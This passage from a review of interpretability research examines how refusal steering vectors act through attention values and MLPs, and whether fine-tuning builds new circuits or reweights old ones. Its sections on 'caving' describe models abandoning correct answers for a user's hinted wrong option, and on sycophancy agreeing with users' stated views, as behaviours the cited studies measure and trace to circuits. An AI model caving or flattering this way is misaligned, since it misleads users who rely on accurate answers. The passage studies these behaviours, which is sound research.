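The swap test is more informative than overlap because it measures whether the shared edges carry the second vector's effect. But a random circuit is a weak control, since it probably leaves out many of the strong edges to late MLPs and to the output, which a vector for almost any behaviour might need. A stronger control would be the circuit of a vector for another concept, such as politeness, at the same layer. If that circuit also transmitted refusal steering, the shared edges would be a general route from this layer to the output. The three vectors are also not fully independent, because some of the answers used to train two of them came from a model steered with the third, the difference of means.

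The vectors might share a circuit despite their low similarity because most of their entries matter little. The researchers zeroed the entries with the smallest average gradient, which measures how much changing an entry affects the logit difference. With 84% of the difference-of-means vector zeroed, Gemma 2 2B still refused 99.5% of harmless requests, compared with 12.5% when they zeroed the same number of entries at random. Zeroing the smallest entries worked nearly as well at this level (97.5%), but with 95% of the vector zeroed, the model refused only 52% of requests, compared with 93.5% under the gradient method. The remaining entries in the three vectors overlapped more than chance would predict.

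### Freezing attention patterns and values

The low scores of query and key edges suggest that steering doesn't need to change where heads attend. These scores alone are weak evidence, because gradient estimates can miss effects on attention, so Cheng and colleagues tested this without gradients. For each new token, they first ran the model without steering and stored its attention patterns. They then ran it with steering on the same text, replaced the attention patterns in every layer with the stored ones, and used this second run to choose the token. The vector could still affect everything except where the heads attended.

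They did the same with the value vectors, which contain the information that heads copy from each position. In two further tests, they subtracted only the steering vector's direct contribution, in one from the inputs to the value projections and in the other from the inputs to the MLPs. The table gives the share of harmless requests that the models refused.

| Condition | Gemma 2 2B | Llama 3.2 3B | Qwen 3 8B |
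|---|---|---|---|
| Steering alone | 100% | 97% | 98% |
| Attention patterns frozen | 97% | 86% | 93% |
| Value vectors frozen | 43% | 1% | 51% |
| Steering vector removed from value inputs | 65% | 11% | 81% |
| Steering vector removed from MLP inputs | 71% | 47% | 38% |

Across the three models and both directions of steering, freezing the attention patterns reduced the steering effect by 8.83 percentage points on average, and freezing the value vectors reduced it by 64. Removing the steering vector from the value inputs alone reduced it by 47 points, so most of the reduction from freezing the values comes from losing the steering vector's direct contribution to them. The rest comes from changes the steering vector causes in earlier heads and MLPs, which then affect the values of later heads.

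The losses can add up to more than the entire effect, so they are not shares of a whole. In Llama 3.2 3B, freezing the values reduced the effect by 96 points, and removing the vector from the MLP inputs reduced it by 50. This can happen if a refusal needs both routes at once. The results also don't show that attention is more important than the MLPs. Averaged over both directions of steering, removing the vector's direct contribution to attention or to the MLPs reduced the effect by almost the same amount (47 and 45 points). Gemma depends more on the values and Qwen on the MLPs, while Llama depends about equally on both. None of these experiments froze the MLPs completely, so there is no MLP figure to compare with the 64 points for the values.

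### The steering value vector

The vector's direct effect on a head's output has a simple form. Before an attention block reads the residual stream, the model normalises it. At position j, it divides the activation h_j by the root mean square (RMS) of its entries and multiplies the result, entry by entry (⊙), by learned weights γ. With steering, the activation is h_j + αs. If c_j = 1/RMS(h_j + αs), the normalised activation is

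c_j (h_j ⊙ γ) + α c_j (s ⊙ γ)

The head multiplies this by its OV matrix, W_OV, and takes a weighted sum over positions. The weight A_ij is how much position i attends to position j. The output at position i is then

Σ_j A_ij c_j (h_j ⊙ γ) W_OV + α (Σ_j A_ij c_j) · (s ⊙ γ) W_OV

Cheng and colleagues call the last factor the steering value vector of the head:

svv = (s ⊙ γ) W_OV

It depends on the steering vector and the head's weights, but not on the text. The text affects only the number in front of it. (Some models normalise again after attention, which adds another set of learned weights.)

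The formula also helps explain why freezing the attention patterns had so little effect. The attention weights at each position add up to 1, so if c_j is about the same at every position, the sum in brackets is about the same wherever the head attends. The vector is present at every position, so a head can copy it from any of them. If the operator added the vector at only a few positions, heads would have to attend to those positions to copy it.

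The paper interprets these vectors with the logit lens, which multiplies an internal vector by the model's output matrix to show which tokens it makes more likely. For the steering vector trained on example answers in Gemma 2 2B, this gave an unintelligible list that included "httphttps" and the Italian word for disambiguation. But the steering value vector of head 1 in layer 16 gave "prohibition", "forbidding" and "safety", and this head produced similar words for all three steering vectors. Another head had a strongly negative score, and its list made sense only with the sign reversed, which gave words related to harm. This head seems to remove from the residual stream what other heads add.

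These word lists are weak evidence at best. The researchers chose which of the top 20 words to display, and the complete lists are noisier. The list for head 7 in layer 17 includes "never" and "malignant", but also the Spanish word for city and several fragments of names. The logit lens also does not account for what later layers do with the vector, and half of the strongest edges in this model lead to MLPs.

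### Other concepts, layers and ways of steering

Cheng and colleagues studied only one concept, chosen partly because steering works unusually well on it. They steered each model at a single layer, the one that worked best for the difference of means, and did not look closely at what the MLPs do with the vector. A separate question is whether the circuit resembles the one the unsteered model uses to refuse a harmful request.

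Results on reasoning tasks suggest that a steering vector's effect depends on its layer. *Small Vectors, Big Effects* (2025) trained steering vectors to improve reasoning, one layer at a time. At many layers, a single vector achieved a large part of the gain from full fine-tuning. But the change caused by an early vector spread out as it passed through the network, and became nearly perpendicular to the vectors trained at later layers. Near the end of the network, the effect ran almost entirely through the MLP rather than attention. Attention patterns may therefore play a minor role in tasks other than refusal, but vectors at different layers may not share a circuit.

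Steering changes attention patterns, even if refusal hardly depends on those changes. *Towards Steering without Sacrifice* (2026) compared attention maps in Gemma 2 2B when the vector was applied to the whole text and when it was applied only to the prompt. Steering the whole text greatly reduced attention among the words of the instruction, while steering only the prompt had a narrower effect. The paper suggests this might explain why prompt-only steering better preserves the model's other abilities. If so, the changes in attention would be mostly a side effect, and freezing the patterns could reduce the damage to other abilities without weakening the steering much. Cheng and colleagues measured only refusal in their freezing experiments, so they did not test whether freezing protects those abilities.

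Another method adds the vector directly to the queries. *Don't Lose Focus* (2026) studies this method and derives a single extra term in the attention scores that describes how it redirects attention. Adding a vector to the residual stream changes queries, keys, values and MLP outputs together. Queries only determine where a head attends, so freezing the attention patterns would remove the whole effect of query steering.

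### Using a circuit to choose where to steer

*Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) notes that most operators choose the steering layer by trial and error, and proposes using the logit lens to predict suitable layers. *COMPASS* (2026) selects attention heads instead. It finds a direction that separates a model's correct attempts at a problem from its incorrect ones, and steers only the heads where an intervention changes the generated answer. Many heads encode the direction, but intervening on very few of them changes the answer.

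*CircuitSteer* (Saadatinia, Razmara and colleagues, 2026) chooses several layers at once. It uses sparse autoencoders that other researchers had trained on the residual stream, and treats the learned features as nodes.

1. Run the model on prompts that show the target behaviour, such as toxic text, and on contrasting prompts. Record the active features at a few layers (6, 12, 18 and 24 in Gemma 2 2B).
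2. Draw an edge between a feature at one of these layers and a feature at the next if both are active on the same prompt and their directions in the residual stream have a cosine similarity above 0.10.
3. For each edge, take the share of target prompts on which it appears and subtract the share of contrasting prompts. Keep the 30 edges with the largest differences.
4. At each layer, average the directions of the features in these edges. Add the averages at all the layers together, with a negative strength to suppress the behaviour.

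These edges are weaker evidence than those Cheng and colleagues use, because nobody has patched them. Two features can be active together and point in similar directions simply because both respond to the same words. Saadatinia and colleagues accept that their criteria only approximate causal influence, and rely on the effects of the steering.

*CircuitSteer* was tested on toxicity (two datasets), anger and sycophancy (here, agreeing with a view the user has stated) in Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B. A result counted only if the behaviour score fell by at least 0.02 and the text's perplexity, a measure of how unpredictable it is, stayed between 0.01 and 1.5 times its unsteered value. *CircuitSteer* was the only one of nine methods to meet these conditions in all eight combinations of model and dataset, and it achieved the largest reduction in three of them. The lower limit of 0.01 is lenient,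 since very low perplexity can indicate repetitive text.

The researchers then removed parts of the method. The table shows how much each behaviour decreased at a fixed strength, with a dash where perplexity was outside the limits.

| Variant | Gemma, toxicity | Gemma, sycophancy | Llama, toxicity | Llama, sycophancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 0.075 | 0.054 | 0.090 | 0.128 |
| No similarity condition | 0.088 | – | 0.073 | 0.093 |
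| Only features that point in opposing directions | 0.046 | – | 0.024 | 0.043 |
| Random projection instead of learned features | 0.062 | – | – | – |
| One layer only | 0.057 | – | 0.090 | 0.193 |

Saadatinia and colleagues conclude that learned features, similar directions and several layers are all necessary. Only the results for sycophancy in Gemma clearly support this. In Gemma, dropping the similarity condition reduced toxicity slightly more than the full method did, and even a random projection achieved most of the reduction. For sycophancy in Llama, steering at one layer worked better than the full method and raised perplexity less. Some of these differences are probably noise. Gemma's toxicity scores have a standard deviation of about 0.20 between prompts, so with 50 target prompts the standard error is about 0.03.

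A control experiment added ordinary difference-of-means vectors at the same four layers of Gemma, to check whether the gains come merely from steering at more layers. These vectors reduced toxicity by up to 0.232, compared with 0.113 for *CircuitSteer*, but they stayed within the perplexity limits at only two of the seven strengths tested, while *CircuitSteer* did so at all seven. On sycophancy, the ordinary vectors exceeded the limits at every strength except zero. *CircuitSteer*'s wider usable range could partly reflect a weaker intervention, because the two kinds of vector may differ in length, in which case the same strength setting would change the activations by different amounts.

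Steering at a strength of −3 slightly weakened the models' other abilities. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, accuracy fell from 46% to 43% in Gemma and from 67.2% to 64.1% in Llama. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, it fell from 23.6% to 22.0% in Gemma and from 82.4% to 80.0% in Llama. Gemma's median perplexity on harmless prompts rose from 27.5 to 30.4, compared with 41.8 or 46.0 under difference-of-means steering at a single layer.

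The selected edges depend heavily on the contrasting prompts. When the researchers replaced the non-toxic prompts with general web text, the new circuit shared few edges with the old one (Jaccard index 0.07). The steering vectors built from the two circuits still had a cosine similarity of 0.60, and toxicity fell by 0.118 instead of 0.167. For sycophancy, which they tested with multiple-choice questions, the same replacement removed the effect entirely because the web text did not share that format. Successful steering is therefore poor evidence that the 30 selected edges are the model's own pathway for toxicity, since a largely different set of edges produced a similar result.

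## Does fine-tuning build new circuits or reweight old ones?

Fine-tuning can change any weight in a model, so it could build a new mechanism for a task instead of using one the original model already has. The first circuit studies of fine-tuned models found that they mostly reused the original model's mechanisms. Later studies found larger changes, but they often used different kinds of tasks and counted different parts of the circuit.

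### Entity tracking in Llama-7B

*Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms* (Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues, 2024) examined how models track which object is in which box. A typical prompt lists seven boxes ("The apple is in box F, the computer is in Box Q, ...") and ends with "Box F contains the", so the next word should be "apple". The researchers compared Llama-7B with three fine-tuned versions: Vicuna-7B, trained on user conversations; Goat-7B, trained on arithmetic using LoRA; and FLoat-7B, which they trained themselves on Goat's data without LoRA. Both arithmetic models were much better at the box task than Llama-7B, although their extra training had nothing to do with boxes.

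Using path patching, the researchers found a circuit of 72 attention heads in Llama-7B. It works in four steps:

1. At the first mention of "F", a few heads collect information about that part of the list.
2. At the "F" in the question, other heads pick this information up.
3. Further heads move it to the last word of the prompt.
4. The heads closest to the output use it to attend to "apple", which makes that word more likely.

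This chain carries the object's position in the list rather than its name. The researchers then tested the same 72 heads in the fine-tuned models, setting all other heads to their average output and leaving every MLP on. They measured faithfulness as the circuit's accuracy divided by the full model's.

| Model | Extra training | Accuracy of full model | Accuracy of Llama-7B's circuit | Faithfulness |
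|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-7B | None | 66% | 66% | 1.00 |
| Vicuna-7B | Conversations | 67% | 65% | 0.97 |
| Goat-7B | Arithmetic, LoRA | 82% | 73% | 0.89 |
| FLoat-7B | Arithmetic, all weights | 82% | 72% | 0.88 |

Random circuits with the same number of heads scored at most 1%.

In the arithmetic models, the old circuit does better than the whole of Llama-7B, so training improved the original mechanism (or the MLPs that the researchers left on). But the full models gained 16 points and the old circuit gained only 6 or 7. More than half of the improvement therefore depends on heads outside it. When the researchers searched Goat and FLoat afresh, they found circuits of 175 heads that contained roughly all of the original one. If all 72 heads were included, the overlap coefficient would be 1 and the Jaccard index only 0.41. Training kept the circuit, but it also more than doubled its size.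 (Path patching ranks heads without determining how many to keep, so the exact size depends partly on the researchers' choices.)

Patching between models gives better evidence of reuse. When Prakash and colleagues copied activations of circuit components from the fine-tuned models into Llama-7B, Llama did better at the task. The copying could only help if Llama's later layers could already use what the fine-tuned heads produced. The researchers traced most of the improvement to stronger information about the object's position.

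Jain et al. (2024), in *Mechanistically Analyzing the Effects of Fine-Tuning on Procedurally Defined Tasks*, reached a similar conclusion from controlled experiments with purpose-built transformers. Fine-tuning rarely altered the models' underlying capabilities and usually added a thin "wrapper" on top of them. When fine-tuning seemed to have removed a capability, a few steps of further training on a related task brought it back.

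### Arithmetic that the model could barely do

In these early studies, the original models could already do the task fairly well. *Towards Understanding Fine-Tuning Mechanisms of LLMs via Circuit Analysis* instead examines tasks on which the original model often fails. The researchers fine-tuned Pythia-1.4B, a small open model, on five kinds of problem:

- addition and subtraction, with separate versions for numbers up to 100, 200, 300, 400 and 500
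- multiplication and division
- continuing a number sequence
- finding the least common multiple of two numbers
- evaluating a linear function.

Full fine-tuning raised accuracy on addition and subtraction up to 100 from 46.9% to 96.8%, and on sequences from 15.7% to 91.5%. LoRA did about as well at the highest rank tested. For the main circuit analysis, the researchers used LoRA and saved a copy of the model, called a checkpoint, at ten points during training. At each checkpoint they used EAP-IG to find the top 5% of edges, on problems that they had kept out of the training data. They summarised the changes with a single rate:

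change rate = (1/n) Σ (Δs from checkpoint t to t+1) / S₀ × 100%, summed over t = 0, …, n−1

Δs is the number of edges (or nodes) that changed between two successive checkpoints, S₀ is the number in the initial circuit, and n is the number of steps between checkpoints. The rate for edges was two to three times the rate for nodes. The changes became smaller as training went on. Most of the edges that entered or left the circuit were in the middle layers, while the early layers hardly changed.

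Edges also changed more than nodes under two other lightweight training methods and under full fine-tuning. The same was true in two larger models, GPT-Neo 2.7B and OPT-6.7B. OPT-6.7B, the largest of the three models, changed most, but the models come from different families, so size may not be the reason.

The researchers conclude that fine-tuning forms a new circuit mainly by reorganising its edges. However, part of the gap between how much edges and nodes change comes from how they are counted. In a circuit made of selected edges, a node drops out only when it loses all its edges. Suppose every node in a circuit has 20 edges, and training replaces ten of each node's edges with others between the same nodes. Half of the edges are then new, but the nodes are the same. The rate also adds up changes between checkpoints, so an edge that leaves and later returns counts twice, even if the circuit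 ends up unchanged.

Even before fine-tuning, the circuits found with EAP-IG had a faithfulness above 80% for most tasks. The lowest value in the main analysis was 77.52%, for addition and subtraction. These circuits can be faithful even though the model gets most answers wrong, because a faithful circuit reproduces whatever the model does, including its mistakes. In the addition and subtraction task, the corrupted prompt swaps the operator, so the circuit contains the edges that respond to the difference between plus and minus. A model can respond to this difference without being able to calculate the answer. The circuits before and after fine-tuning may therefore perform different computations, in which case we should expect a large change in edges.

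As a check, the researchers altered between 10% and 90% of the problems and extracted the circuits again. Pythia's circuits before fine-tuning kept far more of their edges than those of a model with random weights. Pythia's circuits are evidently not noise, but this check does not show that they perform arithmetic.

The edge changes can also help improve training. A method called CircuitLoRA fine-tunes the model once, finds the five layers whose edges changed most, and then trains the original model again with a higher LoRA rank in those layers. With rank 32 there and rank 8 elsewhere, accuracy on sequences was 92.2%, compared with 81.7% when the five layers were chosen at random. The gap was smaller for addition and subtraction up to 300 (82.7% and 77.5%) and smallest for multiplication and division (96.0% and 95.5%). The comparison with random layers shows that the edge changes help identify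 where training needs capacity, but not whether the computation in those layers is new.

### When the prompt contradicts what the model knows

Pandere and colleagues ask whether fine-tuning causes "rewiring", where largely new attention heads become important, or "gating", their word for reweighting. They compared the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.2 3B, Qwen 2.5 3B and Gemma 3 4B on prompts that contradict a known fact. The prompts take two forms. The terse form states the falsehood in one sentence, for instance that Lionel Messi plays basketball, then repeats the start of that sentence for the model to complete. The coherent form is a passage that presents the same falsehood with invented evidence, such as a career in the NBA. The reliance rate is the share of prompts on which the model gives the prompt's false answer.

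Before looking at the results, the researchers fixed a decision rule based on their thresholds for high (above 0.6) and low (below 0.3) overlap.

| Overlap of heads | Overlap of edges | Change in reliance | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | High | Small | No behavioural change |
| High | High | Large | Strict gating |
| High | Low | Large | Gating with rewired edges |
| Low | Low | Large | Rewiring |

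They scored each head by how far a small change in its output would move the model from one answer to the other, and they scored edges with EAP-IG. The next table gives reliance before and after instruction tuning. The edge overlap comes only from the terse prompts.

| Family | Reliance, terse claim | Reliance, coherent passage | Overlap of heads | Overlap of edges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 0.68 → 0.26 | 0.98 → 0.95 | 0.74 | 0.61 |
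| Qwen | 0.65 → 0.22 | 1.00 → 0.88 | 0.60 | 0.39 |
| Gemma | 0.87 → 0.37 | 1.00 → 0.99 | 0.82 | 0.54 |

Instruction tuning made all three models much less likely to accept a terse false claim, by 0.41 to 0.50. This may be surprising, since developers use this training to make models follow the user. The effect almost disappeared when the claim came in a coherent passage. Some of the tuned models also more often gave neither answer. Gemma, for instance, did so on 48 of 870 terse prompts after tuning and on none before.

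The researchers classify Llama as strict gating, and Qwen and Gemma as gating with ambiguous edge results. The important heads stayed in the upper half of the network, and their median position moved by at most two layers.

To test whether the heads cause the behaviour, the researchers took five "context heads", which favour the answer in the prompt, and replaced their outputs with their averages. As a control, they did the same with ten random sets of five other heads from the upper half of the network. The last column shows the share of the model's original reliance that was lost when the context heads were replaced.

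| Model | Change in reliance, context heads | Average change, random heads | Share of reliance lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, base | −0.31 | 0.00 | 46% |
| Llama, instruct | −0.10 | −0.01 | 38% |
| Qwen, base | −0.41 | −0.03 | 64% |
| Qwen, instruct | −0.12 | +0.02 | 55% |
| Gemma, base | −0.83 | 0.00 | 95% |
| Gemma, instruct | −0.34 | 0.00 | 92% |

In all six models, the selected heads had a larger effect than any of the ten random sets. The absolute effect was much smaller after tuning, which Pandere and colleagues attribute to a floor effect, because the tuned models already rarely follow the false claim. The shares in the last column support this explanation, since they fall only slightly within each family.

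"Memory heads", which favour the answer learned in training, mattered less than the context heads. Switching off five of them raised reliance by 0.04 to 0.25, and in both Llama models the increase was no larger than that from the most extreme random set of heads. The evidence that the circuit persists after tuning is therefore stronger for the context heads than for the memory heads.

### Does the decision rule settle the question?

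This rule uses only the overlap of heads to distinguish gating from rewiring. If tuning kept every head but replaced every edge, the result would still count as gating, although someone who thinks of a circuit as a pattern of connections would call it rewiring. The arithmetic study reported stable nodes and large changes in edges, and concluded that training had formed new circuits. If its overlaps were above 0.6 for nodes and below 0.3 for edges, the same data would count as "gating with rewired edges" under Pandere and colleagues' rule. The two studies therefore disagree partly about terminology.

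The rule also gives no verdict for overlaps between 0.3 and 0.6, and the edge overlaps of both Qwen and Gemma fall in that range. Qwen's head overlap of 0.60 only just reaches the upper threshold. It is the average of two Jaccard indices, 0.67 for the top ten context heads (eight shared) and 0.54 for the top ten memory heads (seven shared). If either list had shared one head fewer, the average would have been 0.55 or lower, and the rule would have given no verdict for Qwen. When the researchers ranked heads without separating the two roles, Qwen's overlap on terse prompts was 0.82 for the top ten but 0.54 for the top twenty.

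High overlap also does little to explain why the models' behaviour changed, because overlap can be the same whether behaviour changes a lot or hardly at all. For Llama, the overlap of the top ten heads was 0.67 with both kinds of prompt, but reliance fell by 0.41 with the terse claim and by only 0.03 with the coherent passage.

Gating would explain the fall in reliance on context if tuning had weakened the context heads or strengthened the memory heads. Pandere and colleagues measured each head's role on a scale from −1 (purely memory) to +1 (purely context). Only two or three heads per family switched between memory and context, and the average moved by −0.009, +0.003 and −0.046 in the three families, which is tiny compared with the fall in reliance. However, the index compares a head's two effects, so it would not detect a head that became weaker in both. The ablations show that the heads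 matter in each model, but not that a change in the heads produced the difference between the models. Patching activations from the base model into the tuned one would test this directly, but the researchers leave that to future work.

The results come from models with 3 to 4 billion parameters and one collection of facts, mostly about athletes and their sports. The researchers suggest that methods developed on a base model, such as steering or pruning particular heads, should also work on its tuned version. This is plausible for the context heads, but the researchers did not test it.

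### Moving weights and attention between versions of a model

Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026) ran this more direct kind of test on a different behaviour in *Many Biases, One Circuit*. They gave models multiple-choice questions with a hint towards a wrong option, such as "I think the answer is B". A model "caves" if it answers correctly without the hint but chooses the hinted option with it. In three of the five models tested, eight attention heads were responsible for most of the caving. Resetting their outputs to the values from the prompt without the hint reversed 69% to 92% of the cases of caving, while resetting random sets of eight heads reversed at most 8%.

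If later training had built caving into these heads, restoring their original weights should reduce it. The researchers copied the heads' query and output weights from the base model into the tuned model, and caving barely changed. As a positive control, they copied early layers from a fine-tuned model into its base model, and caving increased. Copying weights can therefore affect this behaviour, but the weights of these heads do not explain the difference in caving between base and tuned models.

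The format of the prompt turned out to matter a great deal. Four of the six base models hardly answered any question correctly in chat format, the special layout that marks the user's and the assistant's turns. They had few correct answers to abandon, so later training seemed to have created the caving. In plain text, the base models caved often. Fine-tuning the Llama 3.1 8B base model on about 200 ordinary assistant examples, none with hints, was enough to produce caving in chat format at the level of a model trained on 939,000 examples. The eight heads that the researchers had found in Meta's own instruction-tuned Llama then accounted for 54% to 73% of the switches. In this case, fine-tuning made an existing circuit work in a new format. (Adding one vector to the base model's activations had a similar effect.)

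Pandere and colleagues gave both versions of each model the same plain text. This makes the comparison fair, but it does not show how an instruction-tuned model treats a false claim that conflicts with a known fact when the claim appears in the chat format people use.

Gupta and colleagues then studied reinforcement learning, the last stage of training, which followed direct preference optimisation. In 12 of 13 comparisons, hints had a stronger effect after this stage than just before it. To find where the difference arises, the researchers ran each version of a model with the attention patterns that the other version produces on the same prompt. They swapped the patterns in only six middle layers, just below the heads that attend to the hinted option. In Tulu-3-8B and OLMo-2-7B, two open models with public checkpoints, the swap moved the effect of a suggested answer 61% to 73% of the way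 to the other version's level.

The first control for this experiment failed because some random sets of layers in Tulu moved the effect about as much as the middle layers did. These sets included layer 17, which contains an important head of the circuit. The researchers then ran new controls that excluded all layers with known circuit heads, and none of the 20 random sets in either model moved the effect by as much as 30%.

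The copying and swapping tests suggest a more precise version of reweighting, in which the heads at the end of the circuit can keep their weights but behave differently because training has changed their inputs from earlier layers. A higher score for a head after fine-tuning therefore doesn't show that training changed the head itself. This result applies mainly to multiple-choice questions, since the same heads played only a modest role in sycophancy in free-form answers.

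### Refusal circuits after three kinds of training

The same base model can also end up with different circuits for the same behaviour. In *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026) used three methods to train each of three base models to refuse harmful requests. The first, supervised fine-tuning (SFT), trains the model to imitate example answers. The second is a version of SFT that adds written reasoning about whether the request is safe. The third, ORPO, is a form of preference training that uses pairs of preferred and rejected answers.

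The researchers used 256 pairs of harmful and harmless prompts. They first patched whole layers, then estimated the effects of the components in the most important layers, and finally used activation patching to measure the effects of the MLPs and the highest-scoring heads. In the table, a positive number means that the component promotes refusal, and a negative number means that it suppresses it.

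| Model | SFT | SFT with reasoning | ORPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | One head in layer 30 has the main effect (−0.33) | The MLP in layer 31 dominates (+0.90) | Effects spread over several MLPs |
| Gemma 2 9B | Similar effects across components | MLPs dominate, with opposite signs (−0.44 and +0.25) | Similar effects across components |
| Qwen3 8B | MLPs dominate and promote refusal | MLPs dominate, and one suppresses refusal (−0.36) | MLPs dominate (up to +0.48) |

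In Llama, the head in layer 30 suppresses refusal after all three kinds of training, but more weakly after training with written reasoning (−0.20) or ORPO (−0.15). These two methods seem to reweight a shared component and give the MLPs a larger role. Qwen depends mostly on MLPs whatever the training method, so the original model also seems to limit what training can change. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that training with written reasoning produces a distinct kind of refusal circuit in all three models.

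Differences between ORPO and SFT may partly come from the data, because ORPO needs pairs of answers and was trained on 11,179 prompts, compared with 20,000 for the other methods. When the researchers resampled the prompts, the ranking of components was stable for reasoning-based training in Gemma (ρ = 0.93), but not for SFT (0.45) or ORPO (0.39). Two runs of the same Gemma checkpoint classified 18 of 256 harmless prompts differently. The researchers used a single random seed for training, so we don't know how much two models trained with the same method would differ. They compared the trained models' circuits with one another, so the results don't show which parts were already in the base model.

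### Confining training to a chosen circuit

If fine-tuning mostly strengthens existing circuits, it should be possible to fine-tune a model by training only those circuits. Researchers have tried this at several levels of detail. *Beyond Transfer Accuracy* (2026), which studies languages with little training data, updates only the attention heads in a task circuit and the model's normalisation layers, about 2.4% of the parameters in two small Llama models. *RESCUE* (2026) looks for a circuit responsible for errors, checks whether switching it off fixes them, and then trains only the corresponding rows of the MLP weight matrices.

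Prakash, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Constructive Circuit Amplification*, tested the idea on school maths problems, with a useful comparison. Their method has three stages:

1. For each problem, generate a correct and an incorrect solution, and find the word at which the incorrect one goes wrong. In one example, the model has just worked out the number of boys in a class and continues "6 girls were absent, but". If the next word is "the", it goes on to the right answer, and if it is "no", to a wrong one.
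2. Find the attention heads and MLP neurons that favour the right word when their output is doubled. This selects between 0.13% and 1.59% of the model's components.
3. Train only these components to prefer the right word.

As one baseline, the researchers trained on the same examples but let any component change. As a second, they used ordinary LoRA on complete solutions. The table shows accuracy on 2,000 test problems when they used the more careful of their two ways to find the decisive word.

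| Model | Original | Circuit only | All components | LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 80.7% | 88.1% | 87.5% | 85.0% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 41.1% | 52.5% | 53.2% | 57.9% |
| OLMo 2 13B | 74.2% | 78.6% | 78.4% | 79.7% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 73.9% | 79.4% | 80.6% | 74.6% |

Training less than 2% of the components produced nearly all of the improvement gained by training every component on the same examples. So a small set of existing components is enough to support the gain. But training only these components did not work better than training all of them, and most of the differences between the two columns are about as large as the variation between runs. Choosing the right word to train on seems to matter more than choosing the components. With the cruder way of finding this word, Gemma 2 2B reached only 44.0% when training was restricted to the chosen components and 50.2% when it was not.

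The table also lacks a control that trains an equally small set of random components. Without it, we can't tell whether the selected circuit is special or whether training many other small parts of the network would have worked as well. The CircuitLoRA experiment included a similar control, using random layers, but its method gave the selected layers extra capacity and did not freeze the others.

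There is only limited evidence that training just a small circuit protects the model's other abilities better than unrestricted training does. With the cruder method, unrestricted training lowered Gemma 2 9B's score on TriviaQA, a test of factual knowledge, by 4.0 points, compared with 0.4 for circuit-only training. With the better method, neither kind of training lowered the score, and across the four models neither was consistently better at protecting other abilities.

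Training can also make a circuit smaller, unlike in the entity-tracking models, where it grew from 72 to 175 heads. *Circuit Condensation* (2026) reports that ordinary LoRA training roughly halved the size of the circuits found with EAP-IG. Edge scores also became more concentrated in 23 of 32 test cases. A method designed to shrink circuits produced circuits 4.7 times smaller than LoRA did. The number of edges a behaviour needs therefore depends partly on how the model was trained, so a smaller circuit after fine-tuning doesn't necessarily mean that the model has lost a mechanism.

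### What decides between the two answers

The clearest cases of reuse come from skills that the base model already had. Llama-7B could solve two thirds of the box problems, and most base models in Gupta and colleagues' tests already followed hints in plain text. Pythia, by contrast, solved fewer than half of the problems on every arithmetic task before fine-tuning, and researchers report that it formed new circuits. Fine-tuning plausibly builds less when a working mechanism already exists.

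But these studies differ in other ways too. Performance on the box task improved as a side effect of training on something else, whereas the researchers trained Pythia on the problems they tested. The Pythia study also counted edges, while Prakash and colleagues compared sets of heads. Pandere and colleagues measured both in the same models and found that edges overlapped less than heads in all three families, so the entity-tracking study might have found more change if it had compared edges. The paper on arithmetic contrasts its results with earlier work that reported only small additions to circuits, but growth from 72 to 175 heads is not a small addition.

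Fine-tuning changes circuits differently depending on the task, even within one model. In Pythia, fine-tuning on addition and subtraction mainly changed connections in the middle layers, while the circuits for the other arithmetic tasks relied more on later layers. The refusal experiments suggest that the changes also depend on the training method and the original model, even when the target behaviour is the same.

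To separate the effect of prior skill from these other factors, researchers would need to vary it while keeping the task, the training and the unit of comparison fixed. The addition and subtraction problems come close, because Pythia's accuracy before fine-tuning falls from 46.9% for numbers up to 100 to 9.9% for numbers up to 500. If a lack of skill leads to more rewiring, the edge change rate should rise with the range of numbers. *Towards Understanding Fine-Tuning Mechanisms of LLMs via Circuit Analysis* reports change rates for all five ranges but does not compare them with the model's starting accuracy.

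## When does fine-tuning do the same thing inside a model as steering?

A steered model and a fine-tuned one can give the same answers without computing them in the same way. Applying the same circuit measure to both would test this, but no published study of a language model seems to have done so. The closest comparison comes from image generators.

Meral, Oktay and colleagues (2026), in *RL Post-Training in Diffusion Transformers Is Activation Steering*, studied diffusion transformers, which turn random noise into an image over many steps. Reinforcement learning had made these models better at tasks such as writing requested words in a picture. The researchers froze each original model, added steering vectors to the outputs of its blocks, and fitted the vectors so that the steered model's predictions matched those of the tuned model. The vectors differ between blocks and between early and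 late steps, but are the same for every prompt and token. On six image models, steering achieved 90.0% to 96.3% of the reward gain from reinforcement learning.

In SD3.5-M, one of the image generators, text tokens and image tokens attend to each other. To find the route by which each intervention affects the image, the researchers reset one route at a time to its output in the original model. They then measured how much of the gain remained in text rendering and in a "preference" score that predicts which images people like.

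| Route reset | Text rendering, steered | Text rendering, tuned | Preference, steered | Preference, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From text tokens to image tokens | 20.5% | 26.4% | 10.5% | 24.5% |
| Between text tokens | 93.6% | 89.6% | 43.8% | 40.9% |
| From image tokens to text tokens | at least 84.4% | at least 84.4% | at least 84.4% | at least 84.4% |

Steering and fine-tuning depend on the same routes, and the two tasks differ in the same way under both. In a swap test that supports this, the model tuned for text rendering kept 95.2% of its gain when it received its text information from the model steered for text rendering, but only 44.0% when that information came from the model steered for preference. The swap test for refusal vectors had no similar control using a vector for a different goal.

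These routes are much broader than circuit edges, since each covers attention in every block. The vectors were also fitted to the tuned model's output, so they may match the tuned model more closely than independently built vectors would.

### When a weight update acts as a constant vector

Suppose LoRA changes only the last matrix W of an MLP, whose output goes into the residual stream. If z is the input to this matrix, the output becomes Wz + BAz. We can split the added term into its average v over many texts and tokens, and a remainder that depends on the input:

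BAz = v + e(z)

The residual stream after layer i is then

r(i) = r(i−1) + a(i) + Wz + v + e(z)

If e(z) is small compared with v, this is the same as adding the steering vector v after layer i. Later layers keep their original weights, so they process the change just as they would a steering vector.

The adapter cannot exactly match a constant for every possible input, because its output, BAz, is zero when z is zero. It can only approximate the constant by using something the inputs have in common, such as a neuron that is active in nearly every text.

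We also need to distinguish a constant direction from a constant vector. As Meral and colleagues point out, a LoRA update of rank 1 can be written as

BAz = b(aᵀz)

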